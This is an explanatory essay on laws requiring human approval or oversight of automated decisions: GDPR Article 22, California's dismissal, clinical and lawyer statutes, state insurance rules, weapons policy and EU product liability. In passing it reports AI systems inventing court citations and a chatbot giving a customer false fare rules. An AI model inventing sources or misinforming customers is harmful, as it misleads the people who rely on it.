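A company can comply with most of the EU AI Act's human oversight rules by making sure that someone can watch a system and stop it. Some other laws go further and require a person to make or sign a decision. For example, if the law only requires supervision, a hospital's software can issue prescriptions while a pharmacist watches for mistakes. But if the law requires a doctor to prescribe, the pharmacist's supervision isn't enough, however good the software is.

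Supervision can work through what Baum and Laux call a switch, but a decision reserved for a person needs what they call a gate, which requires that person's approval. A person can approve every decision without judging any of them, so many of the newer rules also specify what the approver has to do.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

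There are three exceptions. A solely automated decision is allowed if:

- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or
- the person has explicitly consented.

By default, Article 22 requires a person to approve these decisions before they take effect. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a system can decide alone, but the company must let the affected person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

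The logistics firm would need an exception for the version of its hiring agent that sends each rejection after 48 hours unless a recruiter stops it, because nobody looks at most of the rejections. Consent is a doubtful basis, because an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse. For the contract exception, the EU's data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. A firm that gets 1,000 a week would find it harder to argue that it needs such software. Even if it succeeded, any rejected applicant could ask for a person to review the case.

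### When a score is the decision

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and a person make the final decision. The Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only a general outline. It argued that it merely supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

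The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have had rights against the lender, which couldn't explain the score, but not against the agency, which could. Baum and Laux acknowledge that their causal test doesn't settle whether a score legally counts as a decision.

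*SCHUFA* matters for the version of the hiring agent in which a recruiter approves every rejection but sees only a score. If she nearly always follows the score, a court could find that the software had already made the decision, so an approval gate is not always enough under Article 22.

The person has to be meaningfully involved. According to the data protection authorities' guidelines, she needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied a similar standard to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app after software flagged them for fraud. The court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that the person also needs enough time to stop or correct an action before it does harm.

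A loan officer might see that an applicant's low score comes from a phone bill he disputes. She would be meaningfully involved in the decision if she could ask for his side and lend him the money anyway. If she has followed the score in all 5,000 of her cases, that is a reason to look more closely at her work, but not proof that she is rubber-stamping, because the scores might be good.

### The British reform and the EU proposal

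The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit but has since loosened this part. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles. These generally allow companies to make significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. The old prohibition still largely applies to decisions based on sensitive data.

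A British lender that refuses loans automatically no longer has to show that this is necessary for a contract, but it does need someone who can deal with complaints. For most decisions, Parliament has replaced conditions that had to be met beforehand with a right to challenge the decision afterwards. That right protects only people who know about the decision and have the energy to challenge it. A hiring agent that reads an applicant's sick-leave record would still fall under the stricter rule, because that record is health data.

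The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. That could give companies more certainty than the EU's mixture of guidelines and court cases. It could also let a future government lower the standard without a new Act.

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of a package of amendments to EU data law. Article 22 would list the circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The proposal would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. The logistics firm's argument would then no longer fail just because its recruiters could have read the applications themselves. The proposal is separate from the amendment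 that postponed the AI Act's duties, and it takes effect only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.

### Dismissals in California

Some newer laws bar software from making certain decisions alone. On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which applies from 1 July 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), employers may not "rely solely on an ADS" to discipline or dismiss a worker. An ADS, or automated decision system, is software that produces output, such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement.

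If an employer relies "primarily" on the software, it must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses. If she can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss the employee.

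National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reviews timecards and reports that an employee is chronically absent. A person checks his file and finds that he is on protected leave, so the employer can't use the report against him.

In that example, the reviewer found the mistake because she looked at evidence the software had missed. The statute also lets her rely on the software's own data, which is a weaker check. The timecards would show whether the software had miscounted the absences. But if a broken badge reader had recorded a punctual worker as absent, the timecards would repeat the error, and she would have to ask his supervisor.

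The law could apply to a case like that of Luna, the agent in charge of a shop in San Francisco, which recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. If this happened after July 2027 and the company relied mainly on the recommendation, a person would have to check it against the attendance records or other evidence. The company would also have to give the worker a separate written notice saying that it had relied primarily on software and that a person had corroborated the result. The notice would have to name someone he could contact, and he could ask for a description of the data about him that the system used.

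The statute doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts litigation over the phrase. This uncertainty is mostly a problem for employers, because once someone shows that an employer used such software for a dismissal, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. A careful employer will probably have a person corroborate every such decision.

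The penalties are modest, at $500 per violation, though public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. SB 947 doesn't cover hiring, so it wouldn't stop the agent that rejects 900 applicants a week. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice*, he objected that it would have imposed notification duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

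### Refusals of medical care

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before providing a treatment, and can refuse it if they consider the treatment medically unnecessary. News reports have described insurers using algorithms to refuse requests quickly, apparently with little review by a doctor, according to WUSF's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (2026). Insurers deny relying on AI in this way, and Cigna's chief executive told Congress that his company never uses it for a denial.

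Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed bills in 2025 that restrict insurers' use of AI to deny care. Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describes all four as prohibiting it, which is too broad for most of them. Nebraska only forbids refusals based solely on AI, while Texas forbids automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly", as the American Medical Association's *Issue brief state legislative update AI health care* explains. Arizona requires a medical director to exercise "independent medical judgement", according to *Can AI Replace Doctors* (2026). Oklahoma legislators considered a weaker test in early 2026. Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) says their bill required a qualified person to review each determination, but didn't prohibit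 that person from relying on the AI's output.

Suppose a patient asks for a knee scan, and the insurer's software recommends refusing it because she hasn't completed six weeks of physiotherapy. A note in her file explains that physiotherapy would be unsafe. The table shows what each test would plausibly require of the doctor who reviews the recommendation.

| State | Test for a refusal | What the doctor has to do |
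|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma (bill) | A qualified person reviews it first | Look at the case, though she may simply accept the recommendation |
| Nebraska | AI is not the "sole basis" | Base the refusal on at least one thing besides the recommendation |
| Arizona | "Independent medical judgement" | Read the file and reach her own conclusion |
| Texas | No automated system makes it "wholly or partly" | Reach the refusal without the software's recommendation |

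Under the Oklahoma bill, the doctor could click "agree" without ever finding the note. Under Arizona's test she should find it, because she can hardly judge the case independently without reading the file. According to an Arizona House of Representatives summary, the medical director must also hold a full Arizona licence and explain the refusal in writing. A doctor who has to write down why this patient doesn't need a scan is more likely to notice the problem with physiotherapy than one who only has to click "agree".

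Texas has the strictest wording. Insurers there can still use software for administrative support and to detect fraud, so the software could collect the patient's records and send them to the right doctor. But if it recommends refusal and the doctor follows the recommendation, the insurer may have broken the law by letting the software make part of the decision. This restriction protects the doctor's independence, but she also loses the benefit of a good recommendation.

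More states have since passed similar laws. In Iowa, AI may do the initial review of a request, but only a qualified reviewer or clinical peer may refuse it on grounds of medical necessity, according to National Law Review. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* reports that Washington reserves such refusals for licensed professionals, and that from 2027 Utah will require insurers to base refusals on a reviewer's independent medical judgement.

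A law can keep a decision for a person without mentioning AI. Since 2017, Arkansas has allowed only a licensed physician to refuse a request for care, though another qualified person can approve one. The *State AI Health Tracker* notes that this prevents an insurer from using AI alone to refuse care.

These state laws may not last. WUSF reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at overriding most state regulation of AI, arguing that excessive rules hold American companies back. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, but the federal government could challenge state laws in court or persuade Congress to pre-empt them.

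### Licences and signatures

Licensing laws reserve certain acts for trained and accountable people, and most of these laws are older than AI. In much of the world, only licensed professionals can prescribe medicines such as antibiotics. Even software that always chose the right dose couldn't issue a valid prescription by itself unless the law made an exception, as Utah has done for some renewals.

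California made explicit in September 2026 that clinics and hospitals may not use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for licensed people (CalMatters, *AB 1979*, 2026). They also may not have AI direct unlicensed staff to perform such a function. Otherwise, a clinic could have an assistant follow the software's instructions and claim that a human had treated the patient. Appointment reminders and similar messages are exempt if they involve no professional judgement.

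An earlier version of the bill would have prohibited AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement. The California Hospital Association objected that the bill failed to distinguish AI that informs clinical decisions from AI that replaces them. The final version makes that distinction, so a doctor can use software that suggests a diagnosis as long as the clinic takes reasonable steps to ensure she can still exercise her own judgement.

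AB 1979 doesn't list the reserved functions, so what it covers depends on other licensing laws. If legislators allowed software to renew routine prescriptions, the ban would no longer cover those renewals. It's also unclear how the ban applies to clinics that use a tool like IDx-DR, which can diagnose eye disease without a doctor. The FDA's clearance means the tool may be sold for that purpose, but it doesn't obviously settle whether California reserves the diagnosis for a licensed person.

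A professional can delegate a task and still be legally responsible for the result. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research with ChatGPT. The other hadn't used the program, but he had signed the filing without checking the citations and was responsible for them. The judge found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure the accuracy of what they file.

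Many lawyers have since made the same mistake. Mondaq's *California takes significant step forward to regulate the use of AI* counts hundreds of American cases of invented citations and quotations. Daily Journal's *California AI rules for lawyers and arbitrators pass Senate, head to Assembly* cites *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal from 2025. The lawyer in that case had used ChatGPT to improve the writing in his briefs and filed them without reading the result. Of the 23 quotations from court decisions in his opening brief, 21 were invented. The court fined him $10,000 but refused to compensate the lawyers on the other side, who hadn't noticed the fake quotations either.

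California then put the duty into a statute, SB 574, which Newsom signed on the same day as the dismissal law. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence." A filing may not contain any citation that a responsible attorney hasn't "personally verified". California already required a lawyer to sign each filing. By signing, the lawyer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the legal arguments are tenable and that the factual claims have support or are likely to have it. The law firm normally shares responsibility for a violation.

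A lawyer can comply by looking up each decision, confirming that it exists, and checking that it supports the point she cites it for. Software can already do the first two steps, and may do them more reliably than a tired lawyer. The final text leaves some room for this because legislators changed "personally read and verified" to "personally verified", as the amendments in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show. Courts would have to decide whether a lawyer who only runs a checking program has personally verified a citation.

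Arbitrators, who decide disputes privately in place of a judge, face a stricter rule than lawyers. A lawyer can have AI draft an argument if she checks it, but an arbitrator may not delegate any part of the decision-making to generative AI. An arbitrator probably couldn't let it judge which of two witnesses was more believable, even if she reviewed its answer afterwards. The difference makes sense, because a lawyer's client wants a good argument and may not care who wrote it, while the parties to an arbitration have agreed to accept a particular person's judgement.

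### Human judgement over weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the military's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike, although one might expect the law to insist on a human decision most firmly when the decision is to kill someone.

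The directive doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The US government has explained that the "appropriate" level of human judgement is flexible and can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. People can exercise this judgement without controlling the weapon manually, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it, with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

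For example, a ship's commander might activate a system that shoots down incoming missiles, for one hour and within a limited area. She wouldn't choose each target, and might not have time to, but she would have judged beforehand that missiles were likely, that no airliners should be in the area, and that the system could tell missiles from airliners. In Baum and Laux's terms, she exercises anticipatory control, and if she can halt the system during the hour, she may also have a switch. This reasoning would be much less convincing for a drone that searches a city for enemy fighters for a week, because she could foresee far less of what it would encounter.

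The directive requires senior officials to approve many types of autonomous weapon, but not each strike. They must give approval before formal development and again before the military fields the weapon, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. The military must also test the weapons under realistic conditions, and test them again if their operating state changes, for instance through machine learning.

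The directive weakens the claim that grave decisions always need a human signature. One could still argue that the policy is wrong and that a person should approve each killing, but this would require a moral argument that the directive doesn't supply. The directive is also less secure than a statute, because the department can revise it.

### Would a better machine remove the reasons for these rules?

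Supporters of SB 947 mostly defend it by pointing to the errors AI systems make. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, argued that these systems have been "prone to errors, bias, and misjudgments", according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). A person who reviews an AI system's decisions can correct some of these errors but can also introduce new ones, which may outnumber the corrected ones as the system improves.

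Suppose an insurer's software recommends 10,000 refusals, of which 500 are wrong. A doctor who catches 60% of the wrong refusals corrects 300. If she also overturns 2% of the 9,500 correct ones, she adds 190 errors, so the total falls from 500 to 390. Now suppose better software recommends 10,000 refusals, of which only 50 are wrong. At the same rates, the doctor corrects 30 but adds 199 errors, so the total rises from 50 to 219.

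Legislators might still want the doctor there, because a wrong refusal can harm a patient's health while a wrong approval often only wastes money. They would be accepting 199 unnecessary treatments to prevent 30 wrong refusals, which is worthwhile for a cheap scan but not for risky surgery. As the software improves, each wrong refusal prevented comes with more unnecessary treatments. The risk of error may therefore no longer justify requiring a doctor, if someone has shown that the software does better on the cases in question. For this reason Aziz Huq, an American law professor, proposed in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

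People also need a way to contest decisions. A worker accused of absenteeism needs to know the reason, show that he was on leave, and reach someone with the power to change the outcome. A better machine could do much of this by giving clear reasons and reconsidering the case when he sends a doctor's letter. But he would have little reason to trust an appeal to another copy of the same model. In Anthropic's shop experiment, the AI chief executive shared many of the shop agent's blind spots. An independent system might solve that problem, so the need for an independent reviewer doesn't by itself show that the reviewer must be human.

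A person may still be necessary if the worker objects to the rule itself. He might admit that he was late 17 times but explain that his employer had moved his shift to an hour before the first bus. Somebody has to decide whether the attendance policy should apply to him. An employer could let software make exceptions, but someone would still have to answer for how it used that authority. Even so, the need to contest decisions mainly supports a human appeal afterwards, as in the UK's reform, rather than human approval before each decision. Prior approval is more important when an appeal would come too late, such as when a patient needs surgery this week.

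Another reason is dignity. In EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare*, Colorado state senator Lisa Cutter calls it "inhumane" to let machines make decisions that can dramatically affect a person's life. She was defending a law that requires a qualified human to make the final decision when AI recommends refusing coverage. On this view, a person who loses her job or is refused treatment should have her case judged by someone who can understand what the loss means to her. This argument would apply even if the machine made no mistakes.

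The laws fit the dignity argument only partly. Colorado lets AI speed up approvals and requires a human decision only for refusals. If having a machine judge one's medical needs were degrading, a machine's approval would be degrading too, though few patients would complain about it. The difference makes more sense if legislators mainly want to prevent harmful errors. People can also give up some of these protections. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions with explicit consent, and a union contract can waive SB 947 if it provides other protections against algorithmic management. These exceptions suggest that legislators don't think a human decision is owed in every case, but they don't refute the dignity argument, since people can also waive their right to privacy.

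Some people might also prefer to have a machine decide. An applicant who expects a loan officer to be prejudiced against his accent may feel more respected if the decision is made by software that has no information about how he speaks. The argument from dignity seems strongest for decisions that condemn or exclude someone, such as a prison sentence or a dismissal for misconduct, and weak for a routine credit limit.

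Where the dignity argument does apply, a person must consider each case, not just sign the decision. If a manager signs 200 dismissals without reading them, no human being has considered any of those workers' cases. Arizona's requirement of independent medical judgement comes closer to meeting this standard than Oklahoma's bill, which would have let a doctor accept the machine's answer without forming her own view.

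## Who answers when an autonomous system does harm

One premise in the case for human oversight is that someone must answer for any harm a machine does. Many people think every consequential decision needs a person who can be held responsible, because software can't feel guilt, pay damages or lose a licence. Even a doctor who signs a refusal without reading the file is someone the patient can complain about.

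Answering for harm can mean deserving *blame*, *paying* for the harm, or *explaining and correcting* what happened. Blame normally requires a person who could have acted differently. A company or an insurer can pay. Explaining and correcting requires access to the records and the authority to change the outcome. If a hospital's software gives a patient ten times the right dose of insulin, the patient's family may want all three, but they could get one without the others. For example, an insurer might pay even if nobody ever finds the cause.

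### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, because the maker or operator can predict and control its behavior. But a machine that learns may come to behave in ways that neither of them could predict. Matthias concluded that blaming them for the results would be unjust. It makes no sense to blame the machine either, so nobody is responsible.

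The size of the responsibility gap depends on what people could have foreseen. A developer may not be able to predict which prescriptions her software will misread, but she can predict that it will misread some. If she releases it without a limit on the dose, she is to blame for taking that risk. The gap remains when everyone took reasonable care and the machine still did harm. Such cases also occur without AI, for example when a medicine has a side effect too rare for any trial to detect. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that, and it would be wrong to blame someone anyway.

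Another reply is that the law can make a firm pay without finding any individual at fault. Under *strict liability*, a manufacturer pays for the damage its defective product causes, however careful it was. Courts can also find that a company as a whole was careless without identifying which employee made the mistake. An injured patient can therefore get compensation even if the gap is real, though this doesn't close the gap in Matthias's sense, because paying isn't the same as deserving blame.

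### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, made the airline pay for its chatbot's mistake. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt booked two flights for C$1,630.36. The airline refused the reduction because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page that explained this.

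Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Customers had no reason to think one part of the site was more trustworthy than another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

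Rivers didn't need to identify an employee who was at fault, and it made no difference that nobody had approved the chatbot's answer. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers never learned why it was wrong, but Moffatt still got the money.

The case has limited weight. In a message to a legal mailing list, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analyses the problem rather superficially. Another limit is that Moffatt won in negligence, because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and monitored its answers might have a better defence, and its customer might get nothing.

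### The defence that California abolished

California has since ruled out the argument that Rivers saw in Air Canada's case. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Some developers had tried that defence, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The law, AB 316, passed in 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents it as a response to dangers such as AI that has coaxed children into self-harm.

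Under a California law, if software gives a patient the wrong dose, its maker can't defend itself by showing that the model chose the dose without human input. The law doesn't make anyone liable by itself, so the patient still has to prove a claim, such as that the maker was careless. The maker can reply that the software didn't cause the injury or that nobody could have foreseen the error. It can also blame others, such as a hospital that entered the wrong weight, according to a machine-generated summary of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation.

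The defence of unforeseeability matters more here because it is close to Matthias's reason for thinking that nobody is responsible. AB 316 stops a company from blaming the machine, but the company can still argue that nobody is to blame because the harm was unforeseeable. That argument will probably become harder to make as more AI errors become known, since a company can hardly call a mistake unforeseeable when other systems have already made the same kind of mistake.

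### Strict liability for software in the EU

The European Union has gone further by applying strict liability to software. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, lists software as a product and covers products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software includes cloud services, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

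An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court also considers the effects of any ability the product has to keep learning after release.

Proving a defect in a complicated AI system could cost more than the claim is worth, so a court must presume one in certain circumstances:

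- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- The claimant faces excessive difficulties, for instance because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect is likely.

A court can also presume that a defect caused the damage, particularly if the damage is typical of that kind of defect. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

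The second presumption may give human oversight new importance. If a court treats Article 14 of the AI Act as a safety requirement of this kind, the maker of a high-risk medical system without a working stop function would have to prove that the system wasn't defective.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, so even strict liability has a counterpart to the responsibility gap. Developers of language models may find this defence hard to use, because it is already well known that these models sometimes invent facts. Countries may also remove the defence, wholly or in part, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). A manufacturer that still controls its software can't escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect.

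The directive has two large gaps. It compensates people only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It wouldn't have helped Moffatt, who lost only money. It also applies mainly to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, such as importers. A hospital that only uses a system is liable, if at all, under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that each country still sets its own liability rules outside the harmonised ones.

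### Few countries were ready for the deadline

Member states had to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by September (Baird, 2026). Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland reported in early November that 13 states, including France and Spain, had made no significant progress.

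Austria's justice ministry submitted a draft to parliament for consultation in October, but the government still hadn't introduced a bill five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but hadn't published even a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The delay matters to anyone an AI system injures, because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country writes it into law. Until Ireland passes its law, a patient there would have to sue under the older rules, and lawyers disputed whether those rules treated software as a product. The older rules also still cover products already on the market, even in countries that met the deadline. The two regimes are expected to run side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's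 *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The directive doesn't bind the UK, except in Northern Ireland. In October 2026, the UK's Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products too, but its final report isn't due until late 2027.

### What insurers will cover

A right to compensation is worth little if the liable company can't pay, and companies usually pay large claims through insurance. If insurers refuse to cover machines acting alone, companies may therefore keep people involved even where the law doesn't require it.

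Mousa reports that standard American malpractice contracts now often cover only readings "reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician" and exclude diagnoses that software makes autonomously. One insurer, Berkley, has a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion". Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of US malpractice payouts, so few hospitals could afford to carry this risk themselves. A physician's signature may not secure cover either, because if she authenticates 200 scans in an hour, the insurer could argue that she never reviewed them.

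Insurers worry less about the average number of errors than about errors that happen together, like those from the faulty update in the benefits office. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer will rarely pay more than $4 million in a year. If they can only come from one defect in software that every clinic uses, it will pay nothing in most years but owe $1 billion in the year the defect appears.

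A vendor can remove this obstacle by taking on the risk itself. Digital Diagnostics, which sells the eye-screening software IDx-DR, has a product liability policy and promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by the software's misclassifications. The promise applies only if the clinic followed the FDA-approved conditions of use. A clinic that screened a child, for example, would have to pay for a mistake itself. The arrangement works because the conditions are narrow and easy to check. A vendor would take a much bigger risk by making the same promise for an agent that could do almost anything in a hospital.

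Some insurers sell cover for AI failures. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy from the start-up Armilla that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such policies show that AI risk is insurable in principle, though covering a faulty chatbot is very different from covering a hospital whose software diagnoses patients on its own.

Other insurers have been withdrawing. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, describes exclusions for generative AI that insurers introduced in January 2026. In his model, these exclusions mean that a provider can credibly promise only as much as its own capital covers. A client can count on at most the smaller of what a court will enforce and what the provider can pay. If a start-up with €2 million promises to cover losses of up to €50 million, the promise is worth at most €2 million. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy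 and calibrated his model instead of estimating it from data, but this limit doesn't depend on his calibration. A company that can lose only €2 million also has less reason to prevent a €50 million accident.

### A wrong refund and a wrong dose

Suppose an airline's AI agent refunds a customer €40 when the fare rules entitle her to €400. The airline owes her the other €360, whether or not a clerk approved the refund. If the agent instead pays her €4,000, the airline loses €3,600 unless it can recover the money from her or from the agent's vendor. The Product Liability Directive covers neither case, because nobody was injured and no property or private data was damaged.

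A human approver wouldn't change who pays for the refund, though she might prevent the mistake. But checking every refund can cost more than it saves. If 1% of refunds are wrong and each mistake costs the airline €200 on average, checking saves at most €2 per refund, which is less than the cost of five minutes of a clerk's time.

Suppose a German hospital uses software that first went on sale in 2027, and it gives a patient ten times the right dose of insulin. If nobody had to approve the dose, the patient can claim against the manufacturer. The court would probably presume a defect, because a tenfold overdose looks like an obvious malfunction, and causation, because dangerously low blood sugar is typical of an insulin overdose. He might also have a claim against the hospital under national law, for example if it had ignored a warning about the software. But if the hospital hadn't been careless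 and the manufacturer was bankrupt, he might get nothing. The directive lets governments set up compensation schemes for such cases but doesn't require them to.

If a doctor approved the dose, the manufacturer is still fully liable to the patient, because under Article 13 of the European Union's directive a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. The patient may also have a claim against the doctor or the hospital for approving the dose. If the hospital's insurance covers only decisions that a physician has authenticated, the insurer may pay only because the doctor gave her approval. After paying the patient, the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the cost from the hospital under national law.

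The approver therefore makes compensation more secure by adding a second party who can pay. This benefits the patient, but the hospital could provide the same security in other ways. It could buy insurance that covers the software's own decisions, if such insurance is available, or choose a vendor with enough capital and a promise like that of Digital Diagnostics. The better reason for a doctor to approve the dose is that she might notice the extra zero and prevent an injury, which money can't undo. The airline, by contrast, can correct a wrong refund the next day.

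### The moral crumple zone

The doctor who approved the dose could also take blame that belongs to others. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it.

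One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions, and they stalled the plane. They made serious mistakes, but they were part of a system in which the autopilot did most of the flying and handed over control when flying was hardest. Blaming the crash on "pilot error" alone leaves out how that system made their mistakes more likely.

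The hospital's arrangement could have the same effect. Suppose the doctor has ten seconds for each dose and the screen doesn't show the patient's weight. She can't realistically notice the mistake, but her name is on the record. The manufacturer can point to its instructions and the hospital to its policy, both of which require doctors to check every dose. Insurers make this worse if they insist on her signature without asking how much time she had.

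The nearest human is sometimes partly to blame, as the doctor would be if the screen showed a red warning and she had five minutes to read it. Elish's objection applies when a person's responsibility exceeds her control, and a hospital can fix that by giving her more control or less responsibility. Artzt and deVadoss favour putting legal duties on the organisation that lets an agent act without prior review, and want the parties to agree beforehand who is responsible for what. The hospital chose the software and decided how many doses each doctor checks, so it can usually do more than she can to prevent the next overdose.

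### A person for each decision, or a party behind the system?

If answering for harm means paying compensation, no person has to take part in each decision. Injured people need to be able to identify a liable party, and that party needs enough money to pay them. The directive helps with identification by making importers or other businesses in the EU liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU. When several companies in the supply chain are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The directive does less to ensure that the liable party can pay, because it doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of capital. A government that wanted to let a system act alone could add such a requirement.

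People are needed to explain and correct decisions, but they can do most of this work afterwards. An engineer with good logs can find out why the software multiplied a dose by ten, and a manager can suspend the software. The new disclosure rules give companies a reason to keep those logs. In Germany, a court can also order suppliers and software firms that aren't part of the lawsuit to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman. These rules help only people who sue, and a company can avoid explaining itself in court by settling early.

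Harm is hardest to explain when an agent combines one firm's model with another's software and a third firm's data. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a *many-hands problem*. Having a doctor approve the agent's output wouldn't solve it, because she knows less about the model than any of the firms do. It would help more to give one company a contractual right to information from all the others.

Blame is the part of accountability that only people can take, but it is the weakest reason for having a person approve every decision. It is unfair to blame an approver for errors she can't prevent, and if she can prevent them, that is already a good reason to have her there. Someone may still believe that a decision as grave as a prison sentence needs a person who can be ashamed of getting it wrong. That argument is close to the one from dignity, and it doesn't extend to minor decisions such as refunds.

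The need for someone to answer for harm justifies requiring every autonomous system to have a solvent, identifiable party behind it, records that others can examine, and staff who can stop it. That need alone doesn't justify requiring a person to take part in each decision. But a hospital whose insurer pays only for scans that a physician has authenticated still needs the physician, however good the software is, until it finds an insurer or vendor willing to take the risk.

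## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

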